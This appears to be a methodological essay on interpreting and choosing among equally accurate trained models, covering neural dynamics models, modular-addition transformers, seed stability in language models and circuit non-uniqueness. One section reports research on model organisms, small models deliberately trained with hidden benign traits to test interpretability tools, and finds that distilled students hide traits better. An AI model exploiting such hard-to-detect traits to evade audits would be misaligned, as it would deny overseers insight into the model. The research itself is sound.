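1. Choose at least two teachers with different dynamics that could plausibly explain the recording, such as one that settles at a fixed point after the reach and one that keeps rotating.
2. From each teacher, simulate as many training and test trials as the recording has, with the same time bins and the same numbers of held-in and held-out neurons. Match each neuron's average rate and the variability of its spike counts.
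3. Adjust how strongly the latents drive the neurons until the best simulated co-smoothing score is close to the real one, about 0.36. A much higher score would mean that the simulated data are too easy.
4. Run the entire sweep and selection on each dataset, with the same hyperparameter ranges, number of runs, tolerance and tie-breaking rule as for the recording.
5. Find the chosen model's fixed points and compare their number, positions and eigenvalues with the teacher's, using limits set beforehand.
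6. Repeat with new teachers and new simulated spikes, and report how often the chosen model is right.

The analyst should also check whether the teacher has latent activity that doesn't affect any neuron's rate, now or later. The simulated spikes contain no trace of such activity, so no procedure could recover it. The analyst should also leave out fixed points far from the teacher's trajectories, because in one of the systems Sedler and colleagues studied, none of their trained models found a distant fixed point. For LFADS, the analyst should hold the inputs constant while searching for fixed points and compare the inferred inputs with the true ones. STNDT has no fixed points, so the teacher-to-student error can replace them in step 5.

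The analyst should apply a simpler rule, such as picking the highest co-smoothing score, to the same sweeps. Suppose 20 simulated datasets give these invented results:

| | Top score right | Top score wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Chosen model right** | 11 | 5 |
| **Chosen model wrong** | 1 | 3 |

The selection procedure is right on 16 of the 20 datasets, and choosing the model with the top score is right on 12. The 95% interval for the procedure's success rate is 56% to 94%. The two rules disagree on only six datasets, with the procedure right on five and the top score right on one. If the rules were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur 22% of the time. So 20 datasets are enough to detect a procedure that usually fails, but not to show that one rule is better than another. With 200 models per sweep, 20 datasets require 4,000 training runs. Smaller sweeps would require fewer,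 but they would test a different procedure.

Using rival teachers matters as much as the number of repeats. Suppose the procedure finds a rotation in 90% of the datasets from a rotating teacher, but also in 30% of those from a teacher that settles. Finding a rotation in the real recording then multiplies the odds of rotation over settling by only three. An analyst who tested only the rotating teacher would see the 90% success rate and miss the false positives.

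### Success on a simulator and success on the brain

A good recovery rate applies only to systems like the teachers. In *JEDI*, Jamkhandi, Korojy and colleagues (2026) show how much a test can depend on the match between model and simulator. Their method generates a separate set of recurrent weights for each trial. They simulated a teacher whose connection matrix had rank 5, meaning that its connections use only five independent patterns. They limited their model to the same rank, which nobody would know for a real recording. A version without the limit also reconstructed the activity well, but its embeddings, the short codes from which it generates the weights, generalised much worse across tasks.

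Jamkhandi and colleagues also tested the method on a network from the MultiTask family, where it recovered a ring of fixed points that stores a direction. They then applied it to recordings from monkeys' motor cortex. The simulated result makes the method more credible, but a circuit that controls reaching may work differently from a network that remembers a direction.

Adding more teachers helps but can't fully solve the problem. Avitan and Golan point out that the true system is always among the candidates in a recovery test, but not when the data come from a brain. Versteeg and colleagues warn that hyperparameters that gave accurate inputs on the flip-flop data are unlikely to work well on data with different properties. A failed recovery test is therefore more informative than a successful one. If a procedure can't find the right fixed points in data simulated to match the recording,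 there is little reason to trust the ones it finds in the recording.

Experiments that disturb the circuit can provide evidence that simulations can't. Two models may predict the same undisturbed activity but different responses to a brief stimulation, depending on where their fixed points are and which directions attract the state. Sedler and colleagues cite experiments that perturbed neurons with light and found that fixed points helped to predict the circuit's behaviour. Such data are rarely available for a sweep on an existing recording, but researchers can use the tied models to work out which stimulation would best distinguish them.

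## Applying the same checks to transformers and language models

A researcher can read every weight in a transformer, switch off any unit and retrain the whole network from a new seed, none of which a neuroscientist can do with a monkey's cortex. The aim often differs too, because researchers usually want to understand the language model itself, whereas they use an LFADS model to represent a brain. Any structure the brain lacks is therefore an error in an LFADS model, but a mechanism that appears in a language model with only one seed is still a fact about that network.

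It is a mistake to present a mechanism found in one trained model as the way transformers in general do the task, or as a fact about the data. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, give the example of a model trained on medical data. A mechanism inside it shouldn't count as an explanation of the disease unless it reappears in copies trained from other seeds.

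### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) named this problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that score about equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. This is close to the idea of a Rashomon set, but the paper focuses on how such models behave on other kinds of data.

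In one experiment, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with identical settings but different random seeds. On ordinary test images, accuracy averaged 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, it averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images did little to predict how well it would do on pixelated ones.

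This kind of stress test uses inputs unlike the training data, so it can distinguish models that tie on the main score. But like the harder prediction tasks described earlier, it can't detect internal differences that leave every output unchanged.

### Two algorithms for modular addition

Small transformers trained on arithmetic show the internal differences more directly. In modular addition, sums wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59. Many of the networks represented the numbers as points on a circle, with $a$ at the angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/59$ for some whole number $k$. The paper describes two ways of computing the sum from these points.

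The Clock algorithm adds the two angles by multiplying coordinates, using identities such as

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$

The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on. This takes absolute values rather than multiplication, and ordinary ReLU neurons can compute absolute values easily. The two algorithms give each candidate answer $c$ the following scores:

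$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos w(a+b-c), \qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}} \approx \left|\cos \tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w(a+b-c)$$

Both scores are highest at the right answer. The extra factor in the Pizza score is the midpoint's distance from the centre. On a circle of 12 numbers, four pairs that add up to 4 give these scores for the correct answer:

| Pair | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 1 | 1 |
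| 1 and 3 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 0 and 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 11 and 5 | 1 | 0 |

11 and 5 are opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is the centre and the Pizza algorithm gets no answer. Networks therefore use several circles with different values of $k$, since a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted one Pizza network to fewer circles, its accuracy was 91.4% with three and 32.8% with one.

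The table also suggests a test based on the network's score for the correct answer on every pair of inputs. Zhong and colleagues compute the standard deviation of this score among pairs with the same difference $a-b$, average it over all differences, and divide by the standard deviation over all pairs. They call the result distance irrelevance. It is near 0 if the score depends almost entirely on $a-b$, as in the Pizza algorithm. It was 0.17 in their example Pizza network and 0.85 in their example Clock network. A second test compares how the score responds to small changes in each of the two input points. The Pizza algorithm uses only the average of the points, so the responses should be the same. Their similarity was 99% in the Pizza network and 33% in the Clock network.

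They then ran random sweeps over two hyperparameters, the attention rate $\alpha$ and the width of the network, which ranged from 32 to 512. The attention rate blended the trained attention weights with constant ones, from fully constant at $\alpha = 0$ to fully trained at $\alpha = 1$. Among runs with circular representations and 100% validation accuracy, low attention rates gave Pizza networks and high ones gave Clock networks, with a sharp boundary between them. The boundary was at a higher attention rate for wider networks. Accuracy can't be used to choose between the two algorithms here, because all of these runs have the same score.

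An analyst who picked one of the accurate one-layer networks at random would probably find neither algorithm, because only 34% of them had circular representations. The rest arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left most of the analysis of those networks to future work. Among networks with two to four layers, between 6% and 12% had circular representations.

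### One algorithm or two?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, dispute that Clock and Pizza networks differ in this way. They grouped the neurons that respond to the same $k$ and studied each group as a whole. Before its ReLU, a typical neuron in the first layer after attention computes

$$\cos(wa + \phi_L) + \cos(wb + \phi_R)$$

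where $\phi_L$ and $\phi_R$ are shifts that training sets. If the two shifts are equal, this becomes

$$(\cos wa + \cos wb)\cos\phi - (\sin wa + \sin wb)\sin\phi$$

The group's joint activity then depends on only two numbers, however many neurons it contains. These are the coordinates of the sum of the two input points, which is twice the Pizza midpoint. If the shifts are unrelated, the activity depends on four numbers and forms a torus. Neither case produces the Clock representation.

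Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded the original Clock and Pizza example networks and found the two-number form in both. It explained more than 99% of the variance in the groups they examined. They also trained hundreds of new networks, with and without trainable attention, and the shifts were nearly always close to equal. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds a common method at a more abstract level. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and the network combines the groups to pick one.

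This is strong evidence against two separate algorithms in the networks with circular representations. Zhong and colleagues still measured a large difference in distance irrelevance (0.85 versus 0.17), but it presumably arises after a shared first step. The proof also assumes neurons of the form above, which may not describe the networks without circular representations. For a sweep, the dispute is a reason to compare tied models at several layers before concluding that they use different mechanisms, because a test on the outputs alone can make models that differ only in degree look as if they do.

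### Retraining language models from new seeds

Language models take far more compute to train than these networks, but researchers have retrained small ones many times. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) extended Pythia, an open family of language models, to ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. The hyperparameters stayed the same at each size, and the seeds changed the initial weights and the order of the data.

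Many of their measurements inside the models were stable across seeds. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property such as a word's part of speech from the hidden states. On seven such tasks, probe accuracy followed nearly the same course in every seed. Overall benchmark accuracy was also consistent, except in two of the ten largest models, where training loss spiked and final accuracy was unusually low.

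Individual answers were less stable. On multiple-choice questions, agreement between seeds settled at a kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If four options are chosen equally often, two seeds with that kappa give the same answer to about 62% of questions. The probes show that information is present in the hidden states, but not that each model stores it in the same form or uses it in the same way.

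The location of a mechanism can also vary between seeds. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) looked in Pythia models for attention heads that focus on the previous token. (Each layer has several attention heads, and a token is a word or part of a word.) These heads appeared at similar times in training across seeds, but in different layers. The claim that such a head forms at a certain stage of training therefore has better support than a claim about a head in a particular layer, which may hold for only one seed.

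Bali and colleagues measured the stability of attention heads across 26 small architectures, training 50 copies of most and five of the largest. For each head in one copy, they found the head with the most similar attention weights in the same layer of every other copy, then averaged those similarities. In one eight-layer model, the layer average fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. Middle layers were the least stable in most of the deeper models, and the dip was larger in models with more layers.

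Those similarities need a baseline because attention weights are never negative, so even unrelated heads have a positive similarity, and taking the best match in the layer raises it further. Bali and colleagues also found that the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, was more stable than the heads. But they measured the residual stream with CKA and the heads with cosine similarity, so the two results are not on the same scale.

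Bali and colleagues found that replacing Adam with AdamW, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, made heads in the deeper models clearly more alike across seeds and left the quality of the predictions almost unchanged. Weight decay could therefore alter the internals of tied models without affecting their ranking. Bali and colleagues left a wider sweep of hyperparameters to future work.

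### Many circuits in one network

Competing explanations can arise even without retraining. Researchers often explain a network by finding a circuit, a small part of the network that reproduces some behaviour by itself, and then working out what each unit in it computes. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether this method gives a unique answer. They trained a network to compute XOR (true when exactly one of two inputs is true). It had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so it was small enough for them to check every possible circuit.

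They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They also tried the opposite strategy of starting with a candidate algorithm and looking for neurons that carry its intermediate values. They tested those neurons by replacing their activity with their activity on another input and checking whether the output changed as it would under the algorithm. Even with only two candidate algorithms, 159 assignments of neurons passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

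As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the strategy that starts with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that starts with algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation.

XOR on two inputs has only four cases, so it constrains an explanation very little. Networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates. But the problem persisted in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, where the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may be different, but say someone would have to show why.

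They also ask whether uniqueness matters. If the goal is to predict or control a network, any explanation that makes this possible may be enough. It is harder to tell whether two tied networks work in the same way, because a circuit search could find different circuits even if the networks were identical. As with the noise check for dynamics, a sensible baseline is to run the search several times on one network, with different starting points or data, and see how much the results vary.

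### Model organisms and the training method

The nearest thing to a teacher in language-model research is a model organism, a model that researchers train to have a known hidden trait. They then test whether an interpretability tool can find the trait. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) studied how much the result depends on the training method used to instill the trait.

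They built 61 organisms from two base models with about a billion weights each. The traits were harmless: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods. Six taught the trait after the model's normal training, using example conversations, documents that implied the trait, or pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimisation, or DPO), each with and without unrelated data mixed in. The seventh put the trait into the preference data of the model's original training, which is closer to how an unwanted trait might arise by accident.

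Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training so that organisms with the same trait showed it about equally often, nearly always within six percentage points of the seventh method's rate. This matching serves the same purpose as a tie on the benchmark score, because it prevents a tool from succeeding on one organism merely because the trait is stronger there.

Large differences remained. The four tools applied included activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. The seventh method often produced the organisms that were hardest to interpret, but the ranking of training methods otherwise varied with the trait, tool or base model. Mixing in unrelated data, which people expect to hide a trait, had no consistent effect.

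The biggest drop came from distillation, in which a new model (the student) learns the trait by imitating an organism's answers. Szablewski and colleagues trained 96 students. Activation oracles identified the trait 16.3% of the time in students, compared with 41.1% in directly trained organisms. The rate was lowest for students of DPO organisms, at 5.6%. The trait may be harder to identify in students because they learn from ordinary-looking answers, while the usual training data are written in an unnatural style that leaves an obvious mark on the model.

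Changing the order of the training data made little difference, which suggests that the training method matters more than this part of the seed. But the test covered only the cake organisms, whose trait the tools rarely found, so the results had little room to vary.

They advise testing every interpretability tool on organisms made in many different ways, including distilled ones, and not treating the result on any single organism as meaningful. They also want researchers to match how often the organisms show the trait and to report that rate. The models were small and the traits benign, so the percentages may not carry over to something like deception in a large model, but the advice doesn't depend on the exact percentages. The argument for it resembles the argument for using rival teachers in a recovery test.

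### What cheaper runs can stand in for

Few researchers could afford a sweep of frontier-scale models. Even within the Pythia family, where every model trains on the same data, one run of the largest model (12 billion weights) takes about as much compute as 29 runs of the 410-million-weight model.

Small sweeps are good for finding which settings change a network's internals, as Zhong and colleagues did with the attention rate. Some averages can also be extrapolated to larger models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) fitted trends to small models and used them to predict three of four measures of interpretability for an eight-billion-weight model, as well as its validation loss to within 0.11 nats. These models have a built-in layer of human-readable concepts, so the trends may not apply to ordinary language models. In PolyPythias, the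 probes' learning curves correlated at 0.94 to 0.99 across model sizes, but curves that change at the same stages of training will correlate strongly anyway.

A sweep of small models is a poor guide to how much large models will differ from one another. Bali and colleagues found more instability in deeper models, so a sweep of two-layer networks would have made the attention heads look more universal than they are.

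Checkpoints saved during training show when a mechanism forms or changes. In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) computed 14 statistics of the weights at each checkpoint and used a hidden Markov model to sort the checkpoints into stages. With 40 seeds per task, networks learning modular addition took different routes through the stages, while image classifiers all took the same one. Removing two stabilising features from the classifiers made their routes vary as well, so seeds that agree under one training recipe may not agree under another.

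Van der Wal and colleagues used this method to identify their two bad runs, but it needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict final performance reliably, so it would save little computing time. Checkpoints from one run also cannot replace independent seeds.

Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a narrower task, takes much less compute than training from scratch but misses part of the variation between models. D'Amour and colleagues measured how much it misses in BERT, an older language model. They trained BERT from scratch with five seeds and fine-tuned each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. All 100 models did this about equally well, but the correlation between their gender associations for occupations and actual employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

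Their analysis gives an $F$ statistic of 9.66 for this correlation. With 20 fine-tuning runs per version,

$$F \approx 1 + 20\,\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{pretraining}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{fine-tuning}}}$$

so the pretraining seed accounts for roughly 30% of the variance and the fine-tuning seed for the rest. Five pretraining seeds are too few for a precise figure, but a researcher who fine-tuned only one public model would miss that share entirely. The PolyPythias models offer a cheap remedy. Fine-tuning each of the ten seeds at one size five times takes 50 short runs and covers both sources.

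### Which tools transfer

Defining a tie is easier for language models than for neural recordings because test data are plentiful. The paired bootstrap works the same way, except that it resamples whole documents instead of trials.

Cross-decoding also works on transformers. The researcher runs the tied models on the same text and predicts one model's residual stream from another's at each token. The models must tokenize text the same way, and the regression needs far more data than it does for LFADS because the residual stream has hundreds or thousands of dimensions. A high column mean still identifies a model with features that the others lack, but it no longer suggests that those features are spurious, since one seed may have learned something useful that the others missed.

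Few-shot co-smoothing needs more adaptation. Refitting a language model's output layer on a few documents would fail because most of the vocabulary would never appear in them, which is the same problem that silent neurons cause. Fitting a probe with a handful of classes on a few examples avoids this. Van der Wal and colleagues used a related score that combines a probe's errors with a penalty for how much the probe has to learn. But a language model's hidden states serve thousands of purposes, and dimensions irrelevant to one probe may be essential for another task. A low few-shot score could therefore mean that the model encodes more information, so the score can compare models only on the probe's task.

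Language models have no counterpart to the true latent, because nobody knows which hidden states a correct model of English should have, or whether there is a single correct set. Even with a model organism, researchers know the behaviour but not the mechanism, so they can check whether a tool found the behaviour but not whether it described the computation correctly.

Researchers can instead test whether the network uses a feature by deleting it and measuring how much the output changes. This would expose an unused coordinate like model C's. The test is less conclusive in transformers, where Bali and colleagues note that backup circuits can take over when the main one fails. A feature may therefore contribute to the intact network's output even if deleting it changes nothing.

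## Choosing one model or several, and reporting the choice

Whether a researcher can choose among near-equivalent models depends on the purpose of the interpretation. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two purposes that people often confuse. In scientific inference, the researcher uses the model to learn about something else, such as a monkey's motor cortex. In a model audit, the researcher wants to learn about the model itself, for example to find a bug or check that it meets a legal standard.

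For scientific inference, a researcher can interpret any of the tied models, but an audit has to examine the one in use. If a hospital uses a particular network to read scans, another network from the same sweep can't explain that network's decisions, even if it is easier to interpret. The other models only help to show which findings are peculiar to the one in use. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) uses a simple comparison called ambiguity, the share of test cases on which at least two tied models give different predictions. Adding models can't lower this share, so it means little without the number of models.

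Some claims are about a training procedure rather than one model. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained 25 copies of BERT with different seeds, because most published results came from a few released models. On most tasks the original BERT scored within the range of the copies, but it beat them all on one task and did worse than them on a question-answering test. Small differences in training may partly explain these exceptions. For claims about a procedure, the researchers average over seeds and use a bootstrap that resamples both seeds and test examples.

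When the model stands in for another system, a researcher can reasonably interpret the tied model with the least unnecessary structure, interpret several models and keep only the findings they share, or group the models by mechanism and report each group as a competing hypothesis.

### Interpreting the model with the least extraneous structure

Dabholkar and Barak's few-shot score supports choosing a single model, which the researcher can then analyse completely, including its fixed points and its response to a simulated stimulation. Building simplicity into the architecture is another way to get simple latents, but Dabholkar and Barak point out that a score based on prediction can compare models of any architecture.

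The main drawback of reporting one model is that readers can't tell which of its features the others share. The choice can also be wrong, since a model may be selected because it omits a true latent that barely affects the score. Choosing by column mean instead misses extraneous features that all the models share.

### Keeping only shared findings

*Finding Multiple Interpretations in Datasets* (Chak and Anderson, 2026) gives the basic argument for comparing several models. A biologist may conclude from one model that a gene is critical for predicting cancer, but that conclusion fails if an equally accurate model gives the gene little importance. A finding that appears in every tied model is at least not an artifact of a single run.

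Keeping the findings that several models share is different from averaging the models, which can produce a model that doesn't work. Suppose a neuron fires normally only when the product of two of its conductances (how easily currents flow through its membrane) is 4. Cells with conductances of 1 and 4, or 4 and 1, fire normally. A model with the average values, 2.5 and 2.5, would not, because their product is 6.25. *Methods for building accurate models of individual neurons* (Saska and Nowotny, 2016) describes earlier findings that averaging measurements from cells of the same type can produce a model that behaves like none of them. For this reason, *Visualization of currents in neural models with similar behavior* recommends working with a collection of models instead of one average model.

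Freiesleben and colleagues show how to attach an uncertainty to what several models have in common. In their example, a neural network predicts students' mathematics grades, and the question is how the expected grade depends on the student's grade in Portuguese. Networks with similar accuracy gave different curves. The interval around the curve was narrow for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17 out of 20 and wide outside that range, and most of the uncertainty came from the model. If $q$ is the true value and $\hat q$ the value read from a trained model, the average squared error is

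$$\mathbb{E}\big[(q - \hat q)^2\big] = \big(q - \mathbb{E}[\hat q]\big)^2 + \text{Var}(\hat q)$$

Retraining on resampled data measures the second term, the spread, but can't detect the first, an error common to all the models. Freiesleben and colleagues have to assume the first term is zero, and they acknowledge that nobody can test this assumption.

Explanations from different runs can also agree because of how the method is designed. Madsen and colleagues point out that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of the set of equally good models. They therefore fix a library of concepts before training, so that every run explains its output in the same terms. This makes runs easier to compare, but the shared concepts then come from the method and were not discovered in the data.

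A researcher also never sees all the tied models. According to *VAR* (2025), researchers can now list every near-optimal decision tree for a problem, but they can only take an incomplete sample of near-optimal neural networks.

Requiring every model to show a finding is too strict when the tied set is large. If each of 46 models independently has a 98% chance of containing a true feature, the chance that all 46 contain it is only about 40%. Reporting the share of models that show each finding is better than discarding any finding that some models lack.

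### Reporting rival mechanisms

Tied models sometimes fall into groups with different mechanisms, and keeping only what they share would then discard the most interesting question. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, reported such groups as rivals. They studied monkeys that judged either the colour or the motion of moving dots, depending on a cue, and fitted linear models to recordings from the prefrontal cortex:

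$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t$$

Here $x$ is the latent state and $u$ the colour and motion evidence. In one kind of model the cue changed the internal rule $A$, and in another it changed the input weights $B$. Both kinds predicted left-out task conditions about equally well, and much better than a model in which the cue changed neither, so the recording ruled out only the model with no change.

Soldado-Magraner and colleagues then fitted each kind 100 times from random starting points and simulated an experiment that could separate them. The effect of a brief push to the neural activity grew before it faded if the cue changed $A$, but only faded if the cue changed $B$. This difference was consistent across the 100 fits, but much clearer in the full population activity than along the direction that encodes the decision, so an experimenter who measured only the decision signal might miss it. A third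 kind of model, in which the cue changed both $A$ and $B$, fitted equally well and gave an intermediate response. The experiment would therefore measure where the cortex lies on a scale from one mechanism to the other.

They also reported features that the two main kinds of model shared, such as integrating evidence in two distinct phases. A researcher who reports rival models can also report what they have in common.

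Some new experiments will not break a tie. *Degeneracy in neuronal bifurcation landscapes* describes neuron models that have different parameters but behave alike in one environment. When the environment changes, some respond differently but others still behave alike, so the researcher should simulate an experiment before running it to check whether it would separate the tied models.

The answer may also differ between animals. Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, trained rats to judge either the location or the pitch of a series of sound pulses. In their theory, a pulse pushes neural activity in a direction $i$, and the circuit's dynamics turn that push into a lasting change of $s \cdot i$ in the evidence for a choice. A pulse should have more effect when its feature is relevant. The difference between the relevant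 and irrelevant contexts is

$$s_R \cdot i_R - s_I \cdot i_I = \bar s \cdot \Delta i + \Delta s \cdot \bar i$$

where a bar means the average over the two contexts and $\Delta$ the difference between them. The circuit can therefore change its inputs, its dynamics, or both. Pagan and colleagues split the change in inputs into two types, which gives three mechanisms.

When 1,000 recurrent networks were trained on the task, they clustered around the mechanism that changes the dynamics. Other networks were then engineered to cover the whole range of mixtures of the three mechanisms, and all of these performed the task and produced averaged trajectories like those in the recordings. The response to a single pulse was more informative, because one of the two input mechanisms makes it differ between contexts immediately, while the other two mechanisms make it differ gradually. The time course of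 this difference varied among seven rats, and even between the two features in the same rat.

The number of trained models in each group depends on the training method and the hyperparameter ranges, so it is not the probability that the brain uses that group's mechanism. Reporting rival models also has practical drawbacks. The grouping depends on the measure of similarity, and a researcher with an old recording may be unable to run the experiment needed to distinguish the rivals. A single experiment may also distinguish only some of them, as the pulse response did here.

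### Whether the brain uses the minimal solution

A preference for the least extraneous structure is easy to confuse with a belief that the brain uses the simplest circuit. Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks*, give a reason to doubt that belief. They studied a linear network that receives a brief pulse $u$ and has to output its size after a delay $\tau$:

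$$\dot x = -x + Wx + b\,u(t), \qquad y = c^{\top}x$$

Any weights that satisfy $c^{\top}e^{(W-I)\tau}b = 1$ solve the task. Qian and Pehlevan looked for the solutions that minimise two quantities, the sum of the squared weights and the total squared activity over time.

If only the weights are penalized, the best network uses one pattern of activity that persists through the delay. Gradient descent from small initial weights also finds this solution. If activity is penalized heavily and weights only lightly, the best network stays almost silent during the delay. It passes a small signal through a chain of many patterns and amplifies it just before the output. In a simplified version, the best chain length is proportional to $\lambda^{-1/4}\tau^{3/4}$, where $\lambda$ is the relative penalty on the weights, so dividing $\lambda$ by 16 doubles the length.

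Low activity makes the network more sensitive to noise. If $E_x$ is the activity cost and $E_q$ the sensitivity of the output to noise, then

$$E_x E_q \ge \tau^2$$

A network at this limit can halve its activity only by doubling its sensitivity.

Qian and Pehlevan then trained nonlinear networks to reproduce one signal from the anterior lateral motor cortex of mice, the average activity related to an upcoming left or right choice. They trained on the signal only until just after the cue to respond, and tested the networks on the rest. When the penalty on weights was too strong, the output levelled off instead of decaying. When the penalty on activity was too strong, it decayed too fast. An intermediate balance fitted best, and the networks also needed noise during training to maintain the choice signal through longer delays. The tasks required remembering only one variable, and other constraints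 may matter more in real neurons, so this doesn't establish what the cortex minimises. But it is good evidence against assuming that the brain tends towards the same solutions as gradient descent.

It is weaker evidence against the few-shot score, because low weight cost is not the same as little extraneous structure. Every pattern in the chain helps to produce the output, so none of them is extraneous. But some patterns may be so weak in a recording that leaving them out worsens the score by less than the tolerance. In the linear networks without a noise penalty, activity looked low-dimensional even when the weights used many patterns. A model with one persistent pattern might then tie with a model of the chain and be chosen in the tie-break, even though the brain used the chain.

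A sweep may also never produce the brain's solution. In *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) trained 40 networks on each of three tasks, with ten seeds at each of four scales of initial weights. The networks consistently found the standard solution for each task, which stores information in fixed points. The researchers then trained new networks with a penalty on how well their activity linearly predicted that of a standard network, leaving out the part of the activity that drives the output. These networks stored information in oscillations instead.

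The direction of the prediction matters for the same reason as in cross-decoding. If the penalty were based on how well the old network predicts the new one, training could avoid it by adding irrelevant activity to the new network while keeping the standard solution.

The alternative networks were not exact ties, since they usually did somewhat worse under the training conditions, though some did better when noise was high. The study varied only two settings, so a wider sweep might have found more alternatives. On one task, recordings from animals resemble the standard solution more than the alternatives. Qian and Pehlevan reply that unrealistic solutions are still useful for learning when and why simple ones match biology. Even if all the tied models in a sweep agree, other possible solutions may differ from them.

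Supporters of the minimal model can reasonably reply that choosing it limits a researcher's claims to those the data support. If one of two tied models has an additional oscillation, the recording gives no reason to report it, but leaving it out doesn't imply that the brain lacks it.

In Freiesleben and colleagues' framework, a question is identifiable if one could answer it from the best possible predictor together with stated knowledge about the data's probabilities. By this test, the number of states in the earlier hidden Markov example is not identifiable, because the four-state teacher and the eight-state student with duplicates make identical predictions. Choosing four requires a further assumption, such as minimality. A paper can then justifiably claim that four states are enough to explain the recording, but not that the circuit has four states.

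### Searching for tied models that disagree

Instead of hoping that random draws will produce different solutions, a researcher can train for difference. Chak and Anderson train each new model $\theta_{\text{new}}$ to minimise

$$L(\theta_{\text{new}}) + \alpha \sum_i \frac{1}{1 + \delta(\theta_i, \theta_{\text{new}})}$$

where $L$ is the ordinary loss, $\delta$ is the distance from an earlier model $\theta_i$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. They tested this on breast cancer data. They first trained ten ordinary networks and listed the 25 genes with the largest input weights in each. Nine genes were on all ten lists. They then trained three models with a penalty for reusing an earlier model's top genes, starting from a network outside the original ten.

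The three new lists shared no genes. Of their 75 genes, 26 had appeared on at least one of the original lists. The new models' test accuracies were 82%, 78% and 81%, within the ordinary networks' range of 78% to 84%. A researcher who kept only the genes listed by every model would have reported nine from the first ten models and none from all thirteen.

This result is striking, but the third model tied on accuracy and not on sparsity, since its penalty for using too many genes was about seven times the ordinary average. Genes are also often active together, so different gene lists may partly reflect the same biology. Chak and Anderson recommend adding models until performance drops noticeably.

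A researcher with one specific finding can search directly for models that lack it by penalising it. If a model without the finding matches the others' score, the data don't require the finding. If repeated attempts all score clearly worse, the finding has better support, although a better search might still turn up a model that matches the score without it.

### An invented example from sweep to claim

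Suppose a laboratory has a recording like the maze data and wants to know whether neural activity rotates during a reach and what drives the rotation. The numbers in this example are invented.

1. Before training, the laboratory records its hyperparameter ranges, a tolerance of 0.005 bits per spike, and a rule to illustrate the result with the tied model that has the best 128-shot score. It also defines rotation and decides to call it internal if it continues when the model's inferred inputs are switched off.
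2. It trains LFADS models at 40 settings with 5 seeds each. Of the 200 runs, 9 fail.
3. The best model scores 0.362. For 46 models, including the best, the whole 90% bootstrap interval for the gap lies below 0.005. Another 12 are undecided and 133 are worse. The 46 tied models come from 17 settings.
4. The 128-shot scores of the tied models range from 0.09 to 0.27. The model with the highest has a co-smoothing score of 0.360 and the third-lowest column mean.
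5. The laboratory checks each finding in all 46 models:

| Finding | Tied models | Settings with at least one | Top-scoring model | Chosen model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation at about 2 Hz | 46 of 46 | 17 of 17 | Yes | Yes |
| Rotation is internal | 33 of 46 | 13 of 17 | Yes | Yes |
| Oscillation at 6 Hz | 8 of 46 | 5 of 17 | Yes | No |

6. It trains ten more models with a penalty on rotation. The best scores 0.349, well outside the tolerance.
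7. It repeats the sweep on 30 simulated recordings, ten from each of three teachers, which takes 6,000 runs. The procedure finds rotation in 19 of the 20 recordings from rotating teachers and in 1 of the 10 from a teacher that settles. It calls the rotation internal in 8 of 10 recordings when that is true, but also in 5 of 10 when inputs drive it.

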